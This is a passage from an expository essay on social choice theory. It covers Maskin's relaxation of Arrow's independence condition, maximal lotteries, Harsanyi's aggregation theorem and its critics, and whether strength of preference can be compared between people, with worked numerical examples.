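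According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Arrow called the conditions value judgments and recognised that it is sometimes undesirable for a rule to meet all of them. Most of the debate since then has been about the independence condition.

### How independence excludes strength

People usually want independence because it prevents vote splitting. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35 percent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25 percent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would have won. Independence rules out this change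 of winner because no voter's preference between Trump and Kasich has changed.

But the condition rules out more than vote splitting. Suppose 55 percent of people rank the options B, A, C and 45 percent rank them A, C, B. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, A gets 245 points per hundred people and B gets 210. If the 45 percent move C to the bottom, making their ranking A, B, C, A still gets 245 points but B rises to 255 and wins. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed, so independence rules out this change of winner too.

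Maskin argues that C is not splitting anyone's vote in this case, since nobody ranks it first. C's position might instead be useful evidence, because the 45 percent may see a larger difference between A and B when they put C between them than when they put C below both.

Arrow's framework excludes strength of preference in two ways. First, a rule receives only rankings, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His impossibility result no longer holds if a rule may use utilities that are comparable between people. Second, independence prevents the rule from estimating strength from the rankings. Placing ten options between A and B has the same effect on their final order as placing none.

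### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin proposes relaxing independence just enough to allow that evidence. Under his modified condition, the group's ranking of a and b may depend only on which of the two each person prefers and how many other options she places between them. This still rules out the Trump example, because Rubio's supporters never place Rubio between Kasich and Trump.

To justify using rank gaps, Maskin imagines an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options. Suppose a person's utilities for A, B and C are any three levels, say 9, 5 and 2, in some order. The utilities of A and B differ by 7 if she ranks C between them, by 4 if she ranks C last, and by 3 if she ranks C first. The observer considers every assignment of levels to options equally likely, so the average difference between A and B is larger when C lies between them. With three options, it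 is exactly twice as large as when C is first or last, because the outer gap is the sum of the two inner ones.

Maskin shows that Borda's rule is the only one that meets this condition and several others. A rule must also work for all combinations of rankings, treat persons equally and options equally, and respond positively when an option rises in someone's ranking. If separate groups all arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top option must also come top when the groups combine. Finally, the rule must be continuous: if it puts A at least level with B for sets of rankings arbitrarily close to a given set, it must do so for that set too.

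In the three-person cycle, the rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. These rankings are symmetrical, so a rule that treats people and options equally and always gives a consistent ranking must declare a three-way tie. Persons 1 and 3 each place A one position above B, and person 2 places B two positions above A. Because A and B tie, two one-place preferences balance one two-place preference. By the modified condition, the same balance holds in any group with the same gaps between A and B, wherever its members put C. Positive responsiveness then implies that if support for one of the two increases, that option ranks above the other.

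In the five-person example, three people place A one position above B, and two place B two positions above A. A gets 3 points and B gets 4, so B wins.

Maskin points out that none of his requirements involves comparing one person with another. But they lead to a rule that does compare people, because one person who ranks A two places above B always cancels out two others who rank B one place above A.

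Maskin's result depends on its less prominent assumptions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that meet the modified condition and most of the other requirements but differ from Borda's. The requirement about combining groups excludes these rules. Maskin considers it very mild because practically every voting rule in use satisfies it. His proof also assumes infinitely many voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with a limit on how much a small change in preferences can matter.

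Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, relax independence in a different way and arrive at a method based on majority margins instead of Borda's rule. Their method disregards the narrowest win in each cycle. For the 100 delegates, this leaves A and C undefeated. Which way of relaxing independence is better depends largely on whether rank gaps are evidence of strength.

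### When rank gaps mislead

In the original five-person example, the gaps pointed in the right direction. Persons 4 and 5 placed C between B and A, and they cared ten times as much about the choice between A and B as persons 1 to 3 did. But the same rankings fit very different utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Persons 4 and 5 (each) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
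| Sum over all five | 30 | 7 | 2 |

Borda's rule still puts B first, with 7 points to A's 6, although A's social utility is more than four times B's. This happens because the two-place gap between A and B for persons 4 and 5 represents a utility difference of only 2, while the one-place gap for persons 1 to 3 represents a difference of 9.

The signal fails because C is a slightly worse version of B. Everyone who prefers B to A ranks the options B, C, A, and everyone who prefers A ranks them A, B, C. C's position therefore shows which of A and B a person prefers, but not how strongly. Yet Borda's rule treats every supporter of B as having a strong preference and every supporter of A as having a weak one.

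Maskin's observer could not have been misled in this way, because he couldn't tell the options apart. Anyone who knows that B and C are alike and A is different can't treat all assignments of utilities as equally likely. Maskin replies to this kind of worry that a group usually adopts a rule long before it knows what the options will be, and that the assumption is reasonable at that point. This supports using rank gaps as evidence on average, but it is less reassuring once people know the rule and can propose copies to exploit it. A rule that obeys the modified condition also can't correct for the copy, because it is allowed to count the options between A and B but not to consider that everyone places C next to B.

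Maskin also argues that his condition prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler as an option that changes the result when some voters move it from last place to first. C changes the result by moving only to second place. If all five people ranked C last, A would beat B by 8 points to 7. When persons 4 and 5 move C up to second, B wins by 7 to 6.

Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, object more generally that reading utilities off ranks gives them an arbitrary form and assumes that everyone shares it. They also compare what majority voting and Borda's rule sacrifice when the two disagree. In the five-person example, majority voting ignores B's lead in Borda points, 1 out of 7 (14 percent), while Borda's rule ignores the majority's lead in votes, 1 out of 3 (33 percent). They find that majority voting sacrifices less on average over possible sets of rankings. But they use Borda points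 to measure the preference strength that majority voting ignores, so their comparison relies on the same arbitrary utilities.

### Keeping independence and giving up consistent rankings

Brandl and Brandt (2017) take the opposite approach to Maskin. They keep independence and the Pareto principle but drop the requirement that preferences be free of cycles. They also let the group choose lotteries over the options, or mixtures of them, as with the budgets.

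When majorities form a cycle among three fixed options, each option loses to another, so none is best. Allowing mixtures of the options can solve this. Suppose preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in a mixture don't reverse them, and convex, so that mixing two outcomes that are both better than a third gives another outcome better than the third. Then the group finds at least one outcome at least as good as every other, even if some preferences form a cycle.

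With at least five options, a mild symmetry condition on preferences and equal treatment of persons, Brandl and Brandt prove that only one rule remains, provided that people may rank the options in any way. They call it pairwise utilitarianism. For each pair of options, it adds up one vote per person, which gives the majority margin m(a, b), here counted in votes. To compare two lotteries p and q, the group averages the margins over all the pairs that the two lotteries might produce:

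S(p, q) = Σₐ Σ_b p(a) q(b) m(a, b)

The group prefers lottery p to the other lottery if S is positive. When each lottery picks one option with certainty, this is ordinary majority voting. For the delegates, a lottery that gives A and C equal chances beats B, because S is half of 40 minus half of 10, which is 15. The maximal lotteries are those that no other lottery beats.

This is a sum over persons, as the word "utilitarianism" suggests, but it leaves out how strongly anyone feels, and the proof shows that it must. Suppose one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has a higher total than the second, 4/3 against 1. If the first person's utility for the second option rises from 0 to 1/2, the second option has the higher total, 3/2 against 4/3. Neither person has changed which of the two she prefers, so adding utilities violates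 independence.

The one system that survives requires each person to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better result. The 25 delegates who rank the proposals A, B, C, D must then prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain, because the gamble turns out better than B two times in three. That is reasonable if the gap between A and B is about as large as the gap between B and C. But the rule also assigns this preference to a delegate who thinks B is almost as good as A and C would be a disaster.

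Comparing lotteries in this way can also produce cycles within one person's preferences. Take someone who ranks four options a, b, c, d, and consider three lotteries:

- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

She prefers p to q, because q gives her something worse than c three times in five. She narrowly prefers q to r, because q gives the better result in 10 cases out of 25 and r in 9, while both give d in the other 6. She prefers r to p, because r gives her something better than c three times in five. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles and cite experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found significant evidence of people choosing this way.

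## What justifies adding up strengths of preference?

Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, but letting people submit utilities does not by itself avoid the problem. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if each person measures utility on a private scale, and nobody can convert one person's units into another's, the only rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is still a dictatorship. Even a crude comparison between people's utilities removes the impossibility, as Sen (1999) explains in his Nobel lecture.

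### Why private scales don't help

Private utility scales are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zeros and units. If a person's utilities are 5 for B and 6 for A, multiplying by 10 and subtracting 50 turns them into 0 and 10. Changing the unit and zero this way can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use this fact in a short proof of Sen's result. When a rule receives utilities, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on each person's utilities for those two. The result must be the same whatever scales people use, so only the order of each person's two utilities can affect it. A ranking already gives that order, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

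A third option would add information about strength of preference. Person 1 in the five-person example has utilities of 6 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so B lies five-sixths of the way from C to A, and changing the scale doesn't alter that fraction. But independence rules out using C to rank A and B. Counting strength therefore requires either relaxing independence, for instance by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, or assuming that one person's utilities are comparable with another's.

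### What each kind of comparison permits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparisons of gains and losses in utility from comparisons of utility levels. "Person 4 would gain more from a switch from A to B than person 1 would lose" compares gains and losses, while "Person 4 would be worse off under A than person 1 would be under B" compares levels. A group might be able to make only one of these kinds of comparison. The table shows which rules become possible if the rules must also treat people equally and meet Arrow's conditions, with the independence condition applied to utilities.

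| What the group can compare between people | Changes of scale that must not affect the result | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person changes her own unit and zero | None |
| Differences only | Everyone changes to the same new unit, and each person changes her own zero | The sum of utilities |
| Levels only | Everyone stretches the scale in the same way, however unevenly | Following the worst-off person, or whoever holds some other fixed rank |
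| Both | Everyone changes to the same new unit and zero | The sum, following the worst-off, and mixtures such as the average plus the minimum |

The entry for differences comes from *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), in which d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, when differences are comparable and levels are not, the sum is the only rule that meets independence, equal treatment of persons and the strong Pareto principle. The strong Pareto principle requires the group to rank an option higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

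Two people are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose option X gives them utilities of 9 and 1, and option Y gives them 4 and 6. Both options total 10.

1. It doesn't matter who has which utility, so the numbers can go in ascending order: 1 and 9 for X, 4 and 6 for Y.
2. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so subtracting the same amount from both of her numbers changes nothing. Taking 1 from the first person's numbers and 6 from the second's leaves 0 and 3 for X, 3 and 0 for Y.
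3. In ascending order, both options now give 0 and 3, so they must tie.

If Y gave 4 and 7 instead, it would be better for one person and worse for nobody than an option that ties with X, so Y would rank above X. The same steps work for any number of people and always rank the option with the larger total higher.

When a group can compare levels of utility as well, it needs further reasons to choose the sum. Blackorby and Bossert report a result that Maskin proved in 1978 for groups of at least three. The sum is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment, the strong Pareto principle and two further requirements. The first is that the ranking of two options must not depend on how well off people are if they are indifferent between them. The second is that tiny changes in utility must not make the ranking jump. Without the second requirement, a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off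 also qualifies.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

All these results take the utilities as given. The economist John Harsanyi began instead with choices between lotteries, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

Lotteries can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Offer person 1 a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 5/6, then B lies five-sixths of the way from C to A on her scale, which fits her utilities of 6, 5 and 0. Numbers obtained in this way are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four conditions that make them possible:

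- **Completeness and transitivity.** The person can rank all lotteries consistently, just as she ranks options.
- **Mixing.** If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when both include the same chance of some third lottery instead.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

(Economists call the mixing condition "independence", but it differs from Arrow's independence condition.) Someone who meets all four conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The unit and zero point of her utility scale remain arbitrary.

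Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every individual's preferences meet these conditions and that the group's preferences do too. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. According to the theorem, which Mongin (1994) calls one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

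u = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each gives a banana 1 and a coconut 0. Ann gives an apple 0.8, and Bob gives a strawberry 0.6. On the group's scale, the outcome where both get bananas counts as 1 and the outcome where both get coconuts counts as 0. How good is it for the group if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

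Compare two ways of using a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
| Separately | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both rows, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the rows, so the group must be too, and its expected utility must be the same in each. Since coconuts for both people count as 0, the value of "apple and strawberry" equals the value of "apple and coconut" plus the value of "coconut and strawberry".

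We still need to value these two outcomes. If Bob gets a coconut either way, both he and Ann are indifferent between Ann getting an apple and Ann having an 80 percent chance of a banana. So the group values "apple and coconut" at 0.8w, where w is its utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, it values "coconut and strawberry" at 0.6v, where v is its utility when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. The answer is 0.8w + 0.6v, a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

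Equal votes can't satisfy all the conditions of this argument. Suppose three people vote on three proposals. Under each proposal, a different person loses 10 points and the other two gain 1 point each, so every proposal beats the status quo by 2 to 1. Now suppose a lottery picks one of the three proposals with equal probability. Each person has a one in three chance of losing 10 points and a two in three chance of gaining 1, an expected loss of about 2.7, so all three prefer the status quo. But because the group prefers every proposal to the status quo, the mixing condition requires it to prefer the lottery too, even though every member rejects it. This problem doesn't depend on comparing one person's points with another's, because each person weighs only her own possible gains and losses.

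### The weights remain open

The fruit example requires w and v to add up to 1, because bananas for both count as 1, but it gives no reason to choose particular values. With equal weights, the apple and the strawberry are worth 0.7 to the group. If Ann's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, the same two fruits are worth 0.78, and a single banana should always go to Ann. Both choices satisfy every condition of the theorem. Building the weights into the units of the individual scales turns the formula into a plain sum, but that only hides the unequal treatment.

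Dividing the utilities of persons 4 and 5 by ten, as in the earlier example, has the same effect as giving each of them a tenth of the weight of the others. The theorem permits both versions, even though one puts B first and the other A. If persons 4 and 5 each have weight k and the others have weight 1, A's total is 18 and B's is 15 + 20k, so B leads when k is above 0.15. The group doesn't need to know k exactly, since people who disagree about its value may still all agree that it is above 0.15. Similarly, in Sen's example, we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to put everyone's utility on one exact scale.

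The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves mentions an objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people have final authority over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. For example, two people in a legal dispute may both prefer a trial to a settlement because each expects to win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to prefer the trial.

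### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had already sketched another argument in 1953, based on what a rational person would want for a society if she had an equal chance of being any of its members. He took such a choice to be impartial because she can't favour her own position without knowing what it is. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, note that economists took time to recognise how much Harsanyi's two papers had changed their field.

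In the five-person example, she would have a one in five chance of being each person, with that person's situation and preferences. Her expected utility is 18/5 = 3.6 under A, 7 under B and 1.6 under C, so she chooses B. She always chooses the option with the highest average utility, and everyone counts equally because she is equally likely to be anyone. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates".

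But the equal probabilities don't give her a common scale. To calculate 3.6, she must already be able to compare being person 1 under A with being person 4 under A. If she doesn't know whether to divide the utilities of persons 4 and 5 by ten, imagining an equal chance of being either of them won't help her find out.

A gamble may also be the wrong model for a moral decision. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would choose according to the worst position they might end up in. Taking a risk oneself also differs from imposing a loss on someone else. A person may reasonably accept one chance in five of a bad outcome for the sake of a high average, but the person who suffers under the chosen policy never took that gamble.

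### Do choices between lotteries measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but deny that it supports adding up welfare. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities predict which lotteries people will choose, and those choices may depend on how people feel about risk as well as how much they would benefit. In Sen's view, the theorem yields "only linearity", not utilitarianism.

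Suppose that welfare has its own measure, from 0 to 100, and that everyone's lottery utility is the square root of her welfare. Each person is then indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100, because √25 is 5, halfway between √0 and √100. Now compare two options for two people:

| | Welfare of each person | Sum of welfare | Sum of lottery utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
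| X | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Y | 36 and 36 | 72 | 12 |

Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, favours Y, while adding up welfare favours X. Weymark also argues that lottery utilities are only one way of putting numbers on a person's preferences. Squaring them would leave the order of her preferences unchanged, but the group's formula would then have to take the square roots of the new numbers before adding them, so it would no longer be a plain sum.

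Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of welfare. They ask whether she can extend her ranking to lotteries and still satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. In the square-root example she can't. She considers 100 for one person and 0 for the other just as good as the reverse, because both total 100. By the mixing condition, a coin toss between these two outcomes is as good as either. But both people are indifferent between the coin toss and getting 25 each for sure, so the coin toss must also be only as good as that outcome, which totals 50.

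Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, when people's interests are sufficiently varied, such contradictions disappear only if each person's welfare and lottery utility are the same apart from the choice of unit and zero. They offer this as an answer to Sen's objection, not as a complete case for utilitarianism, and it does not determine the weights. A critic can still avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of Harsanyi's conditions. If she drops the rule that the group is indifferent when everyone is, she can prefer the coin toss to a certain 26 each. But she would then overrule two people who both prefer the certain outcome, on a choice that affects nobody else.

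Greaves defends Harsanyi in a different way. She argues that before decision theory existed, "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning. It was reasonably clear that one outcome was better for someone than another, but not whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi used lottery utility to make a vague idea precise, so he did not confuse it with an established quantity called welfare. Sen, by contrast, was willing to rely on introspection to judge the size of gains. Greaves concludes that the dispute is about the meaning of words. Even so, a group choosing between X and Y has to decide which quantity to add up, and it can't settle that by looking at how the word "well-being" has been used.

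### Fair chances and unequal shares

Suppose two people have equal need of a medicine, but there is only one dose. Each has a utility of 1 with the medicine and 0 without it, so giving it to either person produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of one half, which also adds up to 1, so Harsanyi's group is indifferent between tossing the coin and handing the medicine to one of them. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance. That judgment violates the mixing condition, under which a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them.

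Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over. If people care about fair procedures, their own utilities will reflect this, and the sum will favour the coin toss. This reply saves the theorem but weakens its conditions. The more an outcome's description includes how it came about, the fewer actual choices the conditions rule out, because almost any pair of choices can then count as consistent.

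People who object to unequal final outcomes have reason to reject a different step of the proof. In the fruit example, the group had to be indifferent between two coin tosses. In the first, Ann and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, exactly one of them gets a coconut. Someone who values equality might prefer the first because Ann and Bob do well or badly together, even though each person's chances are the same in both tosses.

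Sen calls utilitarianism "distribution indifferent" because only the total matters, however unequally people share it. D'Aspremont and Gevers trace this to the assumption that only differences in utility can be compared between people. Their proof shows that utilities of 9 and 1 tie with 4 and 6 by changing each person's zero. When the zeros are arbitrary, a utility of 1 doesn't indicate that someone is badly off, so a rule can't depend on that fact.

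A sum can still favour equal incomes. If everyone's utility is the square root of their income, two people who split 100 equally have a total utility of about 14.1, compared with 10 if one of them has everything. But if one of them has a disability that halves the utility he gets from any income, the sum is largest when he receives 20 and the other person receives 80. Their utilities are then about 2.2 and 8.9, whereas an equal split would give him about 3.5. He gets less money because he benefits less from it, although even with an equal share he would have been worse off than the other person.

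Harsanyi's lottery utilities weaken the complaint in some cases. In the comparison between X and Y, their sum was higher for the equal outcome because people disliked risk. How strongly the sum counts against inequality of welfare therefore depends on how cautious people are about their own prospects, which may differ from how much inequality they would accept between others. More rules become possible if the group can compare levels of welfare as well as differences, but Roberts (2006) argues that even these rules must leave out a range of distributional questions.

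### Measuring strength without lotteries

Lottery utilities include attitudes to risk, and one remedy is to ask about strength of preference directly. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, propose asking each person to rank the differences between pairs of options. For example, person 1 might be asked whether she would gain more by moving from C to B or from B to A. If her utilities for A, B and C are 6, 5 and 0, she answers C to B, because that move is worth 5 and the other only 1.

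Dyer and Sarin call a set of numbers that reproduces all these answers a measurable value function. If v is such a function, v(a) − v(b) is larger than v(c) − v(d) whenever the person says that moving from b to a is a bigger improvement than moving from d to c. With only three options, her answers show little more than that B is over halfway from C to A. More options make the measurement finer, because one can look for an option exactly halfway between C and A, then for options at the quarter points, and so on. Greaves notes that with enough options, the order of the differences determines everything about the scale except its unit and its zero.

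Comparing differences can give different results from comparing lotteries. Suppose someone considers the step from nothing to $300 as big an improvement as the step from $300 to $1,000. She might still value a coin toss between nothing and $1,000 the same as a certain $200. Her halfway point would then be $300 when measured by differences but $200 when measured by lotteries. Dyer and Sarin say that in general the two measures need not be related in any particular way, but they also show how a group can convert a rule based on one into a rule based on the other with very little extra information from each person. When the outcomes are certain, the group doesn't need lotteries.

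This gives Sen's side of the argument something more definite than introspection about "welfare", since it specifies which questions to ask and what the numbers must reproduce. But the answers are harder to check against behaviour. A person can choose A over B, but she can rarely choose between "moving from C to B" and "moving from B to A". Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that most economists treat preference as only an ordering, because they tie it closely to choice. Asking about differences also doesn't fix the unit of each person's scale, so a group that adds up the numbers still has to decide on the weights. Dyer and Sarin nevertheless think their approach makes comparisons between people easier.

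### Combining ratio judgments

Some decision analysts ask people for ratios instead of differences: how many times as good, or as important, is A as B? This is the usual practice in the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several criteria. For example, one person might judge A to be 8 times as good as B, while another judges it to be half as good.

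If two people's ratios for A against B are 8 and ½, their ordinary average is 4.25, which suggests that A is far better. But the ratios for B against A are ⅛ and 2, which average about 1.06, so the same method also suggests that B is slightly better than A.

The geometric mean avoids the contradiction. For two people, it is the square root of the product of their ratios. For A against B this is √(8 × ½) = 2, and for B against A it is √(⅛ × 2) = ½, so A is twice as good as B whichever way the analyst asks. János Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only method that meets four conditions:

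- Each person's judgment makes its own separate contribution to the result.
- If everyone gives the same ratio, the group's ratio is that number.
- Multiplying everyone's ratio by the same number multiplies the group's ratio by it too.
- Turning the comparison round turns the group's ratio upside down.

The geometric mean also prevents cycles when each person's ratios are consistent, so that anyone who calls A twice as good as B and B three times as good as C also calls A six times as good as C. The group's ratios are then consistent in the same way.

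Taking the geometric mean of people's ratios amounts to adding up their strengths of preference, where a person's strength of preference for A over B is the logarithm of her ratio. This is because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. In the example, the natural logarithms of 8 and ½ are about 2.08 and −0.69, and their average is about 0.69, the logarithm of 2. Equal votes would give a tie, since one person prefers A and the other prefers B. The geometric mean puts A ahead because the first person's preference is stronger.

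Ratios do not solve the problem of weights, even though they have no unit for the analyst to choose, because people can use them differently, as they can any other scale. If the first person habitually said "64 times" where others would say "8 times", the group's ratio would rise from 2 to about 5.7, although she cared no more about the choice than before.

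## Can one person's strength of preference be compared with another's?

B has the larger total utility in the original five-person example, but dividing the utilities of persons 4 and 5 by ten puts A ahead. To add up strengths of preference, a group has to know which set of utilities describes its members, and it cannot learn this from their votes or their choices between lotteries.

The British economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people" (quoted in List (2002), *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). Through introspection, a person can learn about her own feelings but not anyone else's. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had earlier argued that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that we could never detect the difference if it were the same for every kind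 of feeling.

Robbins thought that comparisons between people's strengths of preference were value judgments with no scientific content, but he still saw an important use for them in economics and didn't conclude that policy should do without them. In 1938 he wrote that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) takes this remark as its starting point. His view that such comparisons have no scientific content became orthodox in economics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the influences on Arrow's decision to work with rankings alone.

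Outside economics, people compare strengths all the time. A host who drops Marmite pâté from the menu because one guest finds it revolting, although another mildly likes it, has made a comparison of the kind Robbins ruled out. (The example is List's.)

### Inferring feelings from behaviour

Harsanyi, whose theorem did not specify the weights in the sum, replied to the sceptics in 1955. He argued that if two people make the same choices and show the same reactions, supposing a hidden difference in their feelings is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". When people react differently, psychologists can look for the causes, such as upbringing or health, and estimate how much difference they make.

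As List shows, this reply has to assume that everyone converts feeling into outward signs at the same rate. Suppose a meter could record each person's visible excitement, and it showed 1 when person 1 got A instead of B, and 10 when person 4 got B instead of A. Harsanyi would infer that person 4 gained ten times as much. A sceptic can divide person 4's utilities by ten and add that she shows each unit of feeling ten times as strongly. Both accounts fit every reading of the meter, so even a better meter couldn't exclude the sceptic's account without that assumption.

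That assumption is reasonable for people who are otherwise alike. It is weaker where we already know that people differ in how much they show, as when some families shout and others don't. In such cases, we have evidence for the hypothesis of a hidden difference.

List doesn't need the assumption to be true. He compares the problem with translation, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit passes. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and Quine held that no observation of the speaker would settle which. Yet people translate successfully, because they adopt the simplest scheme that fits what they observe. List argues that even if there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger, a group can compare them by adopting a convention. It might agree to assume that people who show the same signs have the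 same feelings. Or it might choose two reference states, such as deprivation and plenty, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is an equal gain for everyone. That stipulation and each person's choices between lotteries are enough to compare all gains and losses.

This answers the claim that comparisons are impossible, but a group that wants to defend a particular total still needs a reason for its convention for scaling utilities. Translators who choose badly find that conversation breaks down, whereas a badly chosen scale of utilities only produces a different winner, and the members who gain from it may be content.

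Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, defends the more optimistic view that comparison is difficult because our knowledge is limited. If so, rough estimates are useful, and the five-person example showed that they can be enough to rank A and B.

### Counting noticeable differences

Another way to answer Robbins is to find a unit that is the same for everyone. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz suggested in 1952 that a group could add up such steps, counting each person's steps equally.

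Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest change that a person detects with some set probability, usually 75 percent. The psychologist Duncan Luce applied the idea to preferences. Someone who likes sugar in her coffee can't tell a cup with no sugar from one with a single grain, or one grain from two, so she is indifferent at every step although she cares about the total. Luce's model says that she prefers x to y only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold δ:

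u(x) − u(y) > δ

The threshold, the smallest difference a person notices, supplies a unit for comparing strength of preference. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, point out that people's ordinary choices already contain this information, so nobody needs direct access to anyone's mind. Suppose all five people notice differences of half a point. If B is chosen over A, persons 4 and 5 each gain 20 steps and persons 1 to 3 each lose 2, so B wins by 40 steps to 6. If persons 4 and 5 instead notice only differences of at least five points, they each gain only 2 steps, and A wins by 6 to 4. Laboratory experiments could in principle determine which case is real.

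Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, derived the rule that steps should count equally from a principle close to majority voting: if at least half the members prefer X to Y and none prefers Y to X, then X is better for the group. Ng and Singer (1990), in *An argument for utilitarianism*, defend the same derivation. For example, two people might each start with a utility of 10 and notice a change only if it is larger than 1.

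1. Change them to 11.01 and 9. The first person notices her gain, and the second doesn't notice his loss. Half the group prefers the change and nobody opposes it, so it is an improvement.
2. The same holds for any gain just above 1. If the group's ranking makes no sudden jumps, 11 and 9 must be at least as good as 10 and 10.
3. Now start from 11 and 9 and reverse the roles. By the same reasoning, 10 and 10 is at least as good as 11 and 9.
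4. The two states are therefore equally good, and a unit for one person is worth a unit for the other.

A principle that only counts people leads to adding up strengths of preference when it is applied to changes too small for the losers to notice. Argenziano and Gilboa object to this derivation because the principle approves of taking a cent from one person, who won't notice, and giving it to another, who will. They think most people would see something deceptive in that.

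Their own condition avoids such transfers. It considers only changes that affect a single person, and requires the group to prefer one option to another exactly when that person does. If she can't tell the difference, the group must be indifferent too. One noticeable step for any individual therefore counts as one step for the group, whoever she is and however well off the others are. The group's utility, measured at whole steps, is then the sum of everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold.

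The condition introduces the ethical judgment, although it looks harmless. The argument requires both measurable thresholds and the claim that one person's smallest noticeable gain matters as much as another's. Argenziano and Gilboa test it on two bottles of wine, one fine and one ordinary, to be divided between a connoisseur and someone who can barely tell them apart. Counting noticeable steps gives the connoisseur the fine bottle, perhaps because he could always afford to train his palate. They reply that the other person can learn too, and that a sum taken over many years would favour letting her start. This reply helps in the wine example, but it helps less when someone will never learn to tell the difference.

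Steps may not even be equal within one person. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* questions whether the step from weightlessness to the first noticeable weight is as large as the step to a weight just noticeably heavier. And thresholds depend on how consistently people choose. On the logistic curve described earlier, a person with twice the β reaches 75 percent at half the difference, so her preferences get twice the weight. That is right if she is consistent because more is at stake for her, but wrong if she is merely patient. (Models of raters have to assume something about a common scale too.)

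### Giving everyone the same range

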